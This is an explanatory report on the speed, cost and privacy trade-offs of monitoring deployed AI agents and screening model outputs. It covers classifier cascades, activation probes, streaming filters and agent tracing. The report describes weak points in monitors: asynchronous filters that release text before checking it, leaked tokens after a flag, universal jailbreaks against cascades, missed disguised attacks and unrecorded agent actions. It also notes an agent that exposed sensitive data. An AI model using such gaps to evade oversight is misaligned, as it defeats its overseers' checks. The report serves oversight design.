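# Making Deployed AI Systems Observable: What It Costs in Speed and Timely Action

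## What is being traded: being seen and acting in time

The observability of a deployed AI system is how much an outside party can learn about what the system is doing, and how soon. Companies and lawmakers can increase it by screening the system's outputs before release, keeping records, having a person approve important steps, or making sure that other people know they are dealing with a machine. These measures all have drawbacks, usually delay, expense or a loss of privacy, and for some tasks a correct action loses most of its value if it comes late. The trade-off has become harder with the spread of AI agents, systems that take actions through tools or services, often many in a row, with little human direction.

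Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, show how monitoring costs add up using the example of a bank that signs up new customers with AI agents. The agent verifies an applicant's identity, pulls a credit history and flags compliance risks. It does this through tool calls, which are requests to other programs, such as a query to a credit bureau or an entry in the bank's database. The bank could store a record of every call, have a second AI model examine each call before it goes out, or hold back every rejection until an employee approves it. Any of these might catch an agent that has mixed up two applicants with the same name. Depending on the choice, though, the applicant waits longer, the bank pays more, or more people see the applicant's finances.

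The applicant cares about responsiveness, which is how quickly a system completes a useful action after the need for it arises. Her wait starts when she applies and includes the time her file spends in a reviewer's queue, however fast the agent is. Exposure means having one's activity visible to others, including those who may use the information against the system or its user. For example, a fraudster who could watch the bank's agent would soon learn which documents it accepts without further checks. The same information gives the bank observability and exposes the applicant, so it matters who receives it.

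Observability is also different from explainability, which concerns why a system produced a particular output. A complete record might show that the agent queried the credit bureau at 10:02, received a score and marked the application for rejection at 10:03, but not why that score led to a rejection. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) make this distinction in a footnote to *Visibility into AI Agents*. They define visibility as information about where, why, how and by whom AI agents are used, and "why" there seems to mean a person's purpose in running the agent. The bank needs explanations as well. As Srikumar and Nguyen point out, a reviewer who gets a flagged case has to work out whether the agent made a defensible judgement or a discriminatory one, and a list of tool calls is often not enough to tell.

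### Identifiers, monitors and logs

The division of observability measures into agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs comes from Chan and colleagues.

An agent identifier is a mark on an AI agent's requests or outputs that lets others know an agent is acting. It could be a watermark on an image or a header on a request to another program. Its designer has to decide which outputs carry it, who can read it, and whether it also identifies the particular agent. Chan and colleagues would let it carry an "agent card" with details such as the goal the user has set, the tools the agent can use, test results for the underlying model, and the people answerable for the agent. A credit bureau could then turn away agents that lack certain security guarantees.

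Real-time monitoring means analysing an agent's activity as it happens, to flag or filter problems. Software usually has to do this because of the speed and volume of the activity. The monitoring does not require storing any data. Chan and colleagues compare it to a filter in a messaging service that deletes abusive messages without keeping a copy of the chat. Its limit is that the monitor has to decide at once, so it suits clear rules, such as a ban on certain tools or a cap on usage. It can also pause an unusually large transaction until the user confirms it.

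An activity log is a stored record of a system's inputs, outputs and actions. People can use it later to find out what went wrong and whose choices led to it. Logs are also the most likely way to find harm that no single case reveals. If the bank's agent turned down slightly too many applicants from one part of town, a monitor that checked one application would detect nothing odd, but a year of records might show the pattern. Chan and colleagues note that organisations may have to keep such records long after the agent is gone, and that analysts can use them to update real-time monitors to detect new kinds of misbehaviour.

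The parties around an agent get very different views of it. Much turns on the deployer, the organisation that runs an AI system and serves it to users, because inputs and outputs pass through its hands anyway. For the bank, the scheme of Chan and colleagues works out roughly like this:

| Party | Agent identifier | Real-time monitoring | Activity log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer (the bank, or a firm running the agent for it) | Attaches it to outputs | Can watch all inputs and outputs | Can store all inputs and outputs |
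| Tool provider (the credit bureau) | Reads it on incoming requests and can refuse those without one | Can watch and filter requests to its own service | Can store those requests |
| Counterparty (the applicant) | Learns that an agent is acting, if the mark is visible to her | Nothing directly | Nothing directly |
| Regulator | Can trace an action to an agent and to the people responsible | May receive alerts from the deployer | May obtain records for an investigation |
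| Public | May learn of contact with an agent, and how widely agents operate in risky settings | Nothing directly | Nothing directly |

The scheme is weakest when a user downloads a model and runs it independently, with no deployer involved. If the model runs on rented computers, the company that rents them out may notice a large operation. If it runs on the user's own hardware, only the providers of the tools it calls can see anything. Even a tool provider can miss an agent that uses the ordinary website as a person would, instead of the interface meant for software. Chan and colleagues acknowledge both gaps, and they present the measures as options for further study without calling for immediate adoption.

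### When the observer sees it, and who the observer is

To work out how much a measure will delay action, a bank has to know who the observer is and whether the observer sees the activity before, during or after it happens. The bank cannot work this out just by sorting measures by the kind of information they yield.

Whether an agent has to wait for a check depends on when the check runs. The critical path is the chain of steps that must finish before an output or action can go out, so time added there delays the result. A blocking check is on that path. A non-blocking check runs alongside or after the action and can only stop later steps or repair damage. The term "real-time monitoring" covers both kinds. If the bank's monitor inspects a query while it is on its way to the credit bureau, the applicant loses no time, but the bureau receives the query even if it should not have.

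For non-blocking checks, the measure to watch is detection delay, the time between a harmful action and when a person or monitor notices it. Srikumar and Nguyen mention an agent inside Meta that exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours in March 2026 before anyone caught it.

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, make a related distinction between control and oversight. They define control as operational activity, before or during an action, that aims to prevent failures. Oversight happens afterwards or at the policy level and aims to detect and remedy them. They acknowledge that the boundary depends on how the system is defined. An inspector at the end of a production line provides control if counted as part of the same system as the line, and oversight if counted as a separate one. This ambiguity matters little for questions of speed, which depend only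 on whether the product can leave before the inspector has finished.

Controls can also be set in advance, so that they take almost no time at the moment of action. Manheim and Homewood give the example of fuel injector pumps, which run too fast for any human to supervise and stay within limits that engineers have already set. The bank could similarly give its agent no tool for moving money. Some critics would constrain agents this way instead of monitoring them. Srikumar and Nguyen reply that constraints work against predictable failures and that monitoring is for the rest. Manheim and Homewood's argument also suggests a need for monitoring, since preset limits are enough on their own only if the designer has described every situation in which they must hold, and an agent that reads documents from strangers all day will encounter situations nobody described.

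The same fact can be harmless or harmful depending on who sees it. The bank's own monitor ought to detect that the agent never asks for a second proof of income below a certain loan size, and a regulator might reasonably want to know this, but a fraudster could make money from it. Delay can help, because a statistic released a year later, after the bank has changed its procedure, reveals far less that a fraudster could use.

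### Three costs and a little arithmetic

Observability has three kinds of drawbacks: delay in the critical path, use of computing and storage, and loss caused by what observers do with the information. These scale quite differently as an agent's task grows.

Delay adds up over steps. Suppose one application takes 200 tool calls, one after another, and a blocking check of half a second precedes each:

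$$200 \times 0.5\ \text{s} = 100\ \text{s}$$

If each of the agent's 200 calls takes two seconds by itself, a half-second check on each call lengthens the task from 400 seconds to 500. The same check would hardly matter for a chatbot that gives one answer, and it would add five seconds for an agent that makes ten calls. Short runs are common. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) cites a survey in which 68% of deployers limited how long their agents ran alone, typically to at most ten steps before a person stepped in. The delay also depends only on the steps on the critical path. If the agent could split its 200 calls into four equal strands and run them at the same time, the checks would add 25 seconds.

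Human review adds much more delay than automated checks do. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless outputs or actions that a monitor flags. At a rate of 1%, an application with 200 harmless calls produces two false alarms on average. If each one waits ten minutes for an employee, the applicant loses twenty minutes to false alarms and less than two minutes to the automated checks.

If the checks are non-blocking, the agent doesn't have to wait for them, but it may keep acting before their results arrive. With a review that lags ten minutes behind, the result for the first call of this task would arrive more than three minutes after the last call had finished.

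Computing cost depends on the total amount of checking, whether or not anybody waits for it. At a thousand applications a day, half-second checks on every call take about 28 hours of processing daily, even if they run off the critical path. The bank must also pay for storage, which grows with the detail of the log and how long the bank keeps it. Srikumar and Nguyen consider it impractical to keep every model call, reasoning step and tool call, and add that the data is held by several companies that do not share it. Engineering can greatly reduce these costs. Srikumar and Nguyen cite a screening system whose computing overhead fell from 23% to about 1%.

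The loss from exposing information depends on what leaks, and one leaked rule may harm the bank more than a thousand leaked timestamps. This loss has little to do with delay or storage prices, and faster hardware doesn't reduce it. Chan and colleagues worry most about the people who use the agents. When agents do what people used to do themselves, information about an agent may amount to information about its user, and governments or deployers could use it for surveillance. They propose limiting readers to what they legitimately need: totals where possible, records without names if more detail is needed, and identifiable records only for a good reason.

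### Why the question has become pressing

An AI system that only produces text does most of its harm through people who act on the text, and those people have a chance to notice a mistake first. Agents that act directly remove that chance, and the best available figures suggest that developers are equipping more of them to do so. Stein, a researcher at the UK government's AI Security Institute, collected 177,436 agent tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026 for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the leading open standard for connecting agents to outside programs. He separated tools that read or analyse data from "action" tools, which change something outside the agent by editing a file, sending an email or making a payment. Action tools rose from 27% of downloads to 65% over the period.

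Srikumar and Nguyen take their figure for the tools "that agents use" from this study, but Stein counted installations and had no record of how often agents called the tools afterwards. He could match only 3,854 of 19,388 tool packages (MCP calls them servers) to download figures. He also counted each installation as one use of every tool in the package, so a popular package with twenty action tools and one reading tool sharply raises the share of action tools. He warns that the numbers may mostly reflect what developers are trying out. The UK AI Security Institute's summary of the same study, *How are AI Agents used?*, puts the starting share at 24%. The direction of the change looks solid, but its exact size should carry less weight.

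The bank is also not a typical user yet. About 90% of package downloads were for software development and other IT work, and only about 5% were for business management, finance and customer service. But the number of packages that can execute payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. General-purpose tools, such as those that operate a web browser, rose from 41% to 50% of downloads. These tools let an agent use a website as if it were a person.

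There is less evidence about actual calls. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026), tool calls through OpenAI had reached 98 times their January level by August. The foundation has an interest in the protocol's success, and the figure combines calls that take action with calls that only read data. Still, the growth adds to the work of monitoring, since each additional call is one more to check or store.

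Lawyers and economists have long studied how to supervise people who act on someone else's behalf and know more about the work than that person does. Monitoring them is one of the standard answers. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) doubts that monitoring will work as well for AI agents that operate at unprecedented speed and scale and make decisions people cannot interpret. He imagines a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. Kolt asks whether the agent should report back or seek consent along the way, and how often. An agent that asks about every purchase would save the user little work, but one that never asks might leave her unaware of a problem until a customer's lawyer contacts her.

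### The European Union's timetable

In the European Union some of these choices will become legal duties under the AI Act, the bloc's general law on artificial intelligence, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. Among other things, people must be able to oversee "high-risk" systems effectively. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act with effect from 27 July 2026. Its recitals explain that technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The current dates, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) and, for December 2026, William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), are these:

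| From | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices, among them social scoring and manipulative techniques |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Duties to tell users that they are interacting with an AI system and to mark synthetic content; power of the European Commission to fine providers of general-purpose models |
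| 2 December 2026 | Marking duty for generative systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026; bans on systems that generate intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, education and creditworthiness assessment (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in products under the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts (originally 2 August 2027) |

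The new dates are fixed, whether or not the standards are ready. The December 2027 date would apply to the bank's agent if it assesses creditworthiness. However, a high-risk system already in service before that date falls under the duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards. It is unclear how this will work for an agent whose underlying model the bank replaces every few months.

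## Screening outputs before they are released

Suppose the bank also runs a chat assistant, and an applicant asks it which documents count as proof of income. If the bank screens the assistant, her message first goes to an input classifier, a model that scores how likely a text is to be harmful. If the score is high, the system refuses to answer. Otherwise the main model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and an output classifier scores the reply as it grows. The system sends her the text as it is written, but cuts the reply off if the score crosses a threshold.

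Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe a system of this kind. They wrote it at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, and their aim was to stop people from extracting instructions for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their output classifier has to judge a reply before it is finished. After each token it estimates

$$p_t = P(\text{the complete reply is harmful} \mid \text{its first } t \text{ tokens})$$

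and the system halts the reply at the first token where $p_t$ exceeds the threshold. A lower threshold stops more harmful replies, and more harmless ones too. The system cannot undo a halt, so the user never gets the rest of the reply even if it would have turned out to be innocent. The classifier keeps its intermediate results for earlier tokens, which means that each new token adds little work.

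### The wait for the first words

How fast a chat assistant feels depends largely on the time to first token, which NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer* defines as the time from submitting a query to the first generated token. People can start reading a reply while the rest arrives, unless the system checks the whole reply before showing any of it. NVIDIA's *Working with Streaming Output* gives timings for 20 requests to OpenAI's GPT-4o through NVIDIA's own screening software. With streaming, the mean time to first token was 0.55 seconds instead of 3.68, and the longest was 0.9 seconds instead of 7.4.

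This was a small test with what NVIDIA calls a very basic timing script. The faster setting released text before checking it, so the three seconds are the delay caused by holding back a whole reply. A system that held back only part of each reply would probably add a shorter delay.

Many products do hold back only part, in pieces called chunks. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* explains the method for NeMo Guardrails, its toolkit for adding checks to language models. By default the software collects 200 tokens and checks them together with the last 50 tokens of the previous chunk, so that the check covers the whole of a sentence that runs across the boundary. NVIDIA's advice on chunk size is that larger chunks mean fewer checks but a longer wait for the first output. As an illustration, take a reply of 1,000 tokens from a model that writes 50 tokens per second:

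| Chunk size | Checks per reply | If the system checks first: time for the first chunk to fill | If the system releases first: text that can go out before its check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 20 | 1 second | 50 tokens |
| 200 tokens | 5 | 4 seconds | 200 tokens |
| 1,000 tokens (the whole reply) | 1 | 20 seconds | 1,000 tokens |

Small chunks also require more computing, because the tokens in each overlap are checked twice. With chunks of 50 tokens and an overlap of 20, which NVIDIA suggests for fast replies, the checks process 1,380 tokens for this 1,000-token reply, compared with 1,200 at the default sizes.

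### Check first or release first

Once an operator turns on streaming, NeMo Guardrails releases each chunk before checking it. If the check fails, the software ends the stream with an error message, but the user already has the text up to that point. The operator can change one setting to make the software hold each chunk until it has been checked.

Amazon and Microsoft chose the opposite default for their cloud services. According to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* (2026), Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails hold back one or more chunks until they have applied the customer's policies, but customers can choose an asynchronous mode. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service also buffers text by default and returns it in chunks. Any customer can switch to an "Asynchronous Filter", which has no buffer and, according to Microsoft, adds no latency.

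Slow streaming gives customers a reason to switch to the asynchronous filter. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a help page for a developer toolkit, addresses complaints that Azure's replies arrive slowly and in big chunks. One fix it lists, reported by users, is to select the asynchronous filter. A developer who does this turns a blocking check into a non-blocking one, perhaps without thinking of it as a safety decision.

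How much the order matters depends on the text. When text is released before it is screened, detection usually takes a few seconds. Cutting the assistant off at that point limits the damage well enough if it is being rude to the applicant, but reading out another customer's account number takes only a dozen or so tokens. One tester seemed to have beaten Sharma and colleagues' system completely, but an error in the serving software had let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier flagged the reply.

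Checking an agent's tool calls before sending them is easier to justify. The agent has to finish writing each call before sending it anyway, because the credit bureau cannot act on a partial query. Holding the call back therefore adds only the time the check takes.

### Anthropic's two generations of classifiers

Sharma and colleagues trained their classifiers on examples that other models generated from a "constitution". This is a plain-language list of what is allowed, such as explaining high-school chemistry, and what is forbidden, such as purifying restricted chemicals. To cover a new danger, the company can change the list and generate new examples. The classifiers increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate on live requests by 0.38 percentage points.

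Human testers attacked a different version from the one with those two costs. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) acknowledges that the prototype they attacked refused too many requests and used a lot of computing. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack it, offered up to $15,000, and estimate that participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying. Nobody got answers to all ten target questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. The version that refused less and used less computing initially had only automated tests, in which the success rate of attacks fell from 86% to 4.4%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* also mentions a bounty programme that found one universal jailbreak, a way round the safeguards that works for most questions in a field.

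Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe the successor in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Further testing had exposed weaknesses that came from scoring the prompt and the reply separately, so they replaced the pair of classifiers with a single "exchange classifier", which scores the reply in the context of the prompt. It was harder to get past but used 50% more compute, because a larger model now had to process the replies. To reduce the compute, they built a cascade, in which a lightweight classifier checks everything and a more compute-intensive one checks only what the first flags. Finally, they replaced the lightweight classifier with an activation probe, a very small classifier that works from the main model's internal calculations.

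The table below shows their results. An attack counts as serious if it got answers to more than five of eight target questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Computing cost (first generation = 100) | Live requests refused | Serious attacks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 attempts |
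| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 attempts |
| Cascade with activation probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 attempts |

The final system therefore uses less than one-fortieth of the compute that the exchange classifier does. Anthropic estimates that it would add roughly 1% to the compute needed to serve traffic on its Claude Opus 4.0 model. Srikumar and Nguyen cite this fall in overhead.

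The improvement in refusals is less clear. The 0.05% refusal rate is an 87% drop, as Anthropic describes it, from the January 2025 figure of 0.38 percentage points, but only about a one-third drop from the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues found when they reran the first-generation design. That rerun figure was presumably lower because they had retrained the design and set new thresholds. Both intermediate systems refused less than the final one, and the probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the separate classifiers did.

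Still, 0.05% is low. It comes from a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a "shadow" deployment, which normally means that the system scores live requests without acting on the scores. Since nearly all such traffic is harmless, the false alarm rate cannot be much above 0.05%. If the same rate held for each of the 200 tool calls in the bank's example, there would be about one false alarm per ten applications, compared with two per application at a 1% rate. But nobody has shown that a rate measured mostly on conversations carries over to tool calls.

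No tester found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours. There were too few serious attacks to rank the newer systems reliably, and even the comparison with the first generation is not conclusive. At the first generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce between three and four serious attacks on average, but would produce one or none about 12% of the time. The testers' questions and rewards also changed between rounds. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade without a probe, using automated tools and substantial effort. Robustness does not seem to have worsened, and probably improved, while the cost fell sharply.

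### The arithmetic of a cascade

The expected cost of checking one item with a cascade is

$$\text{expected cost} = c_1 + f \times c_2$$

where $c_1$ is the cost of the first check, $c_2$ is the cost of the second, and $f$ is the fraction of items that the first check escalates. In the cascade of two classifiers, the first cost about a third as much as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. Taking the cost of the second check as 1, this gives

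$$\tfrac{1}{3} + 0.1 \times 1 \approx 0.43$$

The cascade therefore uses a little less than half the compute of running the more compute-intensive classifier on everything. The first check accounts for 0.33 of the 0.43, or 77%. A more accurate first check could save at most the other 23%, by avoiding needless escalations, so Cunningham and colleagues needed one that used less compute. A probe brings $c_1$ close to zero. With 5.5% of traffic escalated, as in the shadow deployment, expected compute falls to about 0.055, an eighth of 0.43, consistent with the eightfold saving they report.

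The two-classifier cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier, but only part of that saving came from cascading. A newer, more efficient second-stage model reduced compute by a factor of three on its own.

The formula also gives only an average. If both checks delay the reply, a user whose message the system escalates waits for both, and this will happen to some users far more often than others. A pharmacist who asks about toxic doses all day may trigger the second check on a large share of her questions, while most of the bank's customers would never trigger it.

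A cascade also misses any harmful exchange that its first check doesn't flag. If the first check flags 98% of harmful exchanges and the second confirms 95% of those, the system catches about 93%. Designers therefore set the first check to flag exchanges readily. Cunningham and colleagues set its threshold so that it flagged the vast majority of the attacks in their internal test data. They could accept many false alarms at this stage because a flag led to a second check instead of a refusal.

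Which items should go to the second check? In *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) derive the best possible rule for classifiers in general. It escalates an item $x$ when

$$P(\text{second model is right} \mid x) - P(\text{first model is right} \mid x) > c$$

where $c$ is the price of using the second model, in the same units as the cost of an error. In practice nobody knows these probabilities, and many systems simply escalate whenever the first model is unsure. The shortcut works well if the second model is about equally reliable on everything. It does worse if the second model is a specialist, if the labels are noisy, or if live traffic differs from the training data. Safety screening is likely to have some of these problems. There are borderline requests on which experts would disagree about the correct label, and for those the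 expensive model may do no better than the cheap one, so the money and the wait are wasted.

### Reading the model's own activations

For every token, a language model calculates long lists of numbers at each of its layers. These are its activations, and it normally discards them after use. A linear probe turns them into a score:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot a + b)$$

Here $a$ is the list of activations, $w$ and $b$ are values learned from labelled examples, and $\sigma$ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The main model has already calculated $a$, so the only extra work is to multiply each number by its weight and add up the results. Cunningham and colleagues give an example based on Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. A probe that uses every layer of the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters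 needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

A probe that reacted to single tokens would raise many false alarms, so Cunningham and colleagues train theirs on a score averaged over 16 tokens. The training labels apply to whole exchanges, and an exchange that ends harmfully often begins harmlessly, so a simple training method would push the probe to flag harmless openings. They therefore give most of the weight in training to the tokens the probe scores as most harmful. The probe can then score the opening of a harmful exchange as harmless with little penalty, but training heavily penalizes a high score anywhere in a harmless exchange.

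When the probe escalates an exchange, the system combines the probe's score with the separate classifier's, giving them nearly equal weight. On about 7,000 stored attack attempts, the combined score did better than either score alone, apparently because the probe and the classifier make different mistakes. In 2025, Anthropic had tested an add-on slightly larger than this probe, a classifier that reused the main model's calculations and added one layer's worth of computing. It did slightly better than a separate classifier that added about 25% more computing. Anthropic warned against taking that result at face value before attackers had a chance to adapt to the new classifier. The same warning applies to any test on stored attacks, so the human testing of the complete system is stronger evidence.

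If the bank's assistant runs on another company's model, the bank cannot use a probe, because it receives only text and the activations stay on the provider's computers. *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token* (Manohararajah and Thangarasa, 2026) makes this point and adds that each model needs a probe trained for it. The bank can rely on the provider's screening, but the provider screens for weapons instructions, not for mistakes about proof of income. To check outputs against its own rules, the bank has to run a separate classifier at full price or host an open model and train a probe on it.

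### Google's probes and OpenAI's two tiers

Google DeepMind also uses activation probes. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested them on prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash that ask for help with cyberattacks, and their findings shaped the probes that Google now runs in Gemini products. Anthropic's cascade uses one threshold, and its probe never refuses anything by itself. The cascade in the Gemini paper uses two thresholds. The probe passes prompts that score below the lower one, flags those that score above the upper one, and defers to a language model on the rest.

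Using the probe alone cost over 10,000 times less than using a language model as the classifier. Deferring about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. Kramár and colleagues also report that a cascade can beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. The 8% and one-fiftieth figures probably come from different settings. By the cascade formula, deferring 8% of average-length prompts would cost about a twelfth as much as running Flash on everything, so the cheaper setting must defer fewer prompts or much shorter ones. The error bars are also wide and overlap for most of the settings compared.

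Long prompts were the main difficulty for the probes that Kramár and colleagues tested. A simple probe that averaged its score over the whole prompt missed 99% of the attacks hidden in very long prompts, because the harmless text outweighed the attack in the average. The probe they selected for further tests scores a prompt by its highest average over any ten neighbouring tokens, and it missed only 3%. Training an older design on long prompts also worked, but it made training 22 times as expensive. Against attacks that another model had rewritten to be less obvious, the selected probe missed 42% and Flash missed 21%. The researchers say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt. The study covers only prompts and leaves probes on the model's replies for later work.

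Some of these misses reflect a choice to limit false alarms. Kramár and colleagues set the thresholds by counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because real attacks are rare. The selected probe still flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts and 6.7% of harmless questions about computer security, while Flash flagged 0.3% and 14%. Security professionals ask questions that look like an attacker's, so many of the false alarms from this kind of screening fall on them.

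OpenAI screens for biological misuse in two tiers. Cunningham and colleagues describe the first as a fast classifier that determines only whether the content concerns biology. According to Manohararajah and Thangarasa, a reasoning model then decides whether the user may see the response, and the system covers user messages, tool calls and final answers on all traffic to the "thinking" versions of GPT-5. Sorting by topic is easier than recognising an attack, and an attacker may find it harder to disguise the subject than the intent. The drawback is that harmless biology content, such as students' homework, also goes to the slower tier, so $f$ in the cascade formula is at least the share of traffic that is about biology.

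### Milliseconds per check

The companies publish much more about the computing that screening requires than about the delay it adds. Manohararajah and Thangarasa give some of the few figures in milliseconds, but some of these are simulated, and the figures come from Exstill, which is designing a chip for small models such as screening classifiers.

| Check | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Prompt Guard 2, smaller version (22 million parameters) | 19.3 ms | Meta's figure, on an older NVIDIA A100 chip, for 512 tokens |
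| Meta's Prompt Guard 2, larger version (86 million parameters) | 92.4 ms | Same |
| 14-token verdict from a model with 1.7 billion parameters | 26.8 ms | Exstill's measurement on an NVIDIA B300 |
| 14-token verdict from a model with 4 billion parameters | 39.0 ms | Same |
| The same two verdicts on Exstill's planned chips | 0.70 and 1.00 ms | Estimates; the chips do not exist yet |

The Exstill rows include the time the classifier takes to write its verdict but not the time it takes to process the text first, so they understate how long a complete check takes and are not directly comparable with Meta's. Manohararajah and Thangarasa also concede that better-tuned software on the NVIDIA chip would roughly halve the gap.

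Even on high estimates, these times are short compared with the wait for a chunk to fill. In the earlier illustration, a 200-token chunk took four seconds to fill, and classifying it would take about a hundredth of that. A designer who wants to check output before releasing it, without annoying users, should therefore shrink the chunks before looking for a faster classifier. Scoring every token, as Anthropic does, shrinks each chunk to a single token, which is practical because the classifier or probe does so little work per token.

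Manohararajah and Thangarasa argue instead that the computing, energy and time needed for each check force companies to ration screening and choose less accurate classifiers, and that a faster chip would remove the need to do so. Their case is stronger for computing and energy than for delay. On the NVIDIA chip, the larger of their two classifiers takes 12 milliseconds longer per check than the smaller one. That delay would matter in an automated trading firm's pre-trade checks, but a person reading a reply would not notice it.

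For a bank that has to buy a separate classifier, accuracy is likely to matter more than milliseconds of delay. Exstill ran several open classifiers on a thousand harmless prompts that sound toxic. Its own 4-billion-parameter model flagged 7% of them and Meta's Llama Guard 4 flagged 11%, but two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard flagged 73% and 82%, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard flagged 91%. The prompts were among the hardest of their kind, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary traffic, and the company was testing its own product against competitors. Still, the differences are too large to ignore when a single false alarm can put an applicant in a ten-minute queue.

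For the bank's agent, 200 blocking checks at 39 milliseconds each would add about eight seconds to a 400-second task, while half-second checks would add 100 seconds. The delay is this small only when the check gives a short verdict. A classifier that reasons about a written policy before it answers takes much longer. To limit that delay in its own Safety Reasoner, Manohararajah and Thangarasa report, OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to select what the Reasoner assesses and sometimes runs it asynchronously, so that the reply does not have to wait.

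## Recording what agents do and reviewing it afterwards

The bank could also record what its agent does without interrupting it, and check the record later. The agent waits only for the recording, which usually takes far less time than a blocking check. Whether the bank can accept finding mistakes only afterwards depends on how soon someone reviews the record and whether anyone can still correct the mistakes.

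### How a trace is made

The usual record of an agent's run is a trace, which engineers developed for large websites. *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) describes how Google followed a single web search that could involve thousands of machines. The software gave each search a random number, the trace ID, and passed it along with every request between machines. Each machine logged its piece of the work, called a span, with its start and end times, the trace ID and the ID of the "parent" span that caused it. Engineers could later reconstruct the search by collecting all the spans with its trace ID.

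The same structure suits AI agents. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for traces, has conventions under which a run of an agent, a model call and a tool call each become a span, as *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) explains. A trace of the bank's agent might begin like this, with the same trace ID on every row:

| Span | Parent | What happened | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
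| 1 | None | Agent handles one application | 0.0 s | 400.0 s |
| 2 | 1 | Model reads the application and asks for a credit history | 0.0 s | 1.5 s |
| 3 | 1 | Tool call to the credit bureau, which returns a score | 1.5 s | 2.0 s |
| 4 | 1 | Model reads the score and asks for proof of income | 2.0 s | 3.5 s |

Model calls are easy to record because most agents make them through a few standard software libraries. In *Benchmarking LLM Serving Systems for Agentic AI Workloads with XPerf*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) put a wrapper around those libraries that records every call without any change to the agent's code. Tool calls are harder to record because they have no common interface. A tool may be a web search, a typed command or a piece of custom code. The wrapper method also works for tools built with popular agent frameworks, but programmers have to add a line of code to each of the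 others. Because programmers may forget this, XPerf also checks for gaps between calls. If no other call has finished in the 20 milliseconds before a call starts, XPerf reports that the agent was probably doing something unrecorded.

Traces often break where one agent hands work to another. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* describes a system in which five agents each keep their own log, and an engineer has to join the logs to follow one request. The remedy is to send the trace ID with the message. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that does this and records a span at both ends of the handoff. If the bank's agent passed a file to a fraud-checking agent at another firm, the two firms would have to agree to do the same.

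Even a complete trace of tool calls can leave out most of what an agent did. If an agent runs a command that starts three other programs, the trace has one entry for the command and nothing about the programs. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) therefore records from the operating system, which every program has to go through to open a file or use the network. It also captures the text that passes between the agent and its model, and matches that text to the recorded actions. The matching relies partly on timing, since an action within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model's reply probably came from that reply.

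Timing doesn't help trace an effect to the agent if the effect comes hours later, for instance when another program opens a file the agent left behind. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore attaches a label to each file or network connection the agent touches. Any program that later uses the file inherits the label, which leads back to the original exchange with the model. The researchers have not yet measured how often the labels spread too far or fail to spread.

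### What recording costs in time and storage

In Google's system, creating a span took about 200 billionths of a second. Writing it to disk took much longer, so the software collected spans in memory and wrote many at once while the search carried on. This buffering takes most of the recording work off the critical path, but data still in memory can be lost if the machine crashes, and reviewers see everything a little later. Half of Google's trace data reached the central store within 15 seconds. About a quarter of the time, though, the slowest 2% could take many hours to arrive, and reviewers there could not react to that data until it did.

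Even with buffering, Google's web searches were 16.3% slower on average when every request was recorded. Sigelman and colleagues reduced the delay by sampling, or recording only some requests. Recording one request in two slowed searches by 9.4%, and recording one in sixteen slowed them by 2.1%, which is within the experiment's margin of error. At one in 1,024 they could detect no delay, and Google's first production version used that rate.

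Recent measurements on AI agents show smaller delays, even though these tools record every run:

| Tool | What it records | Test | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
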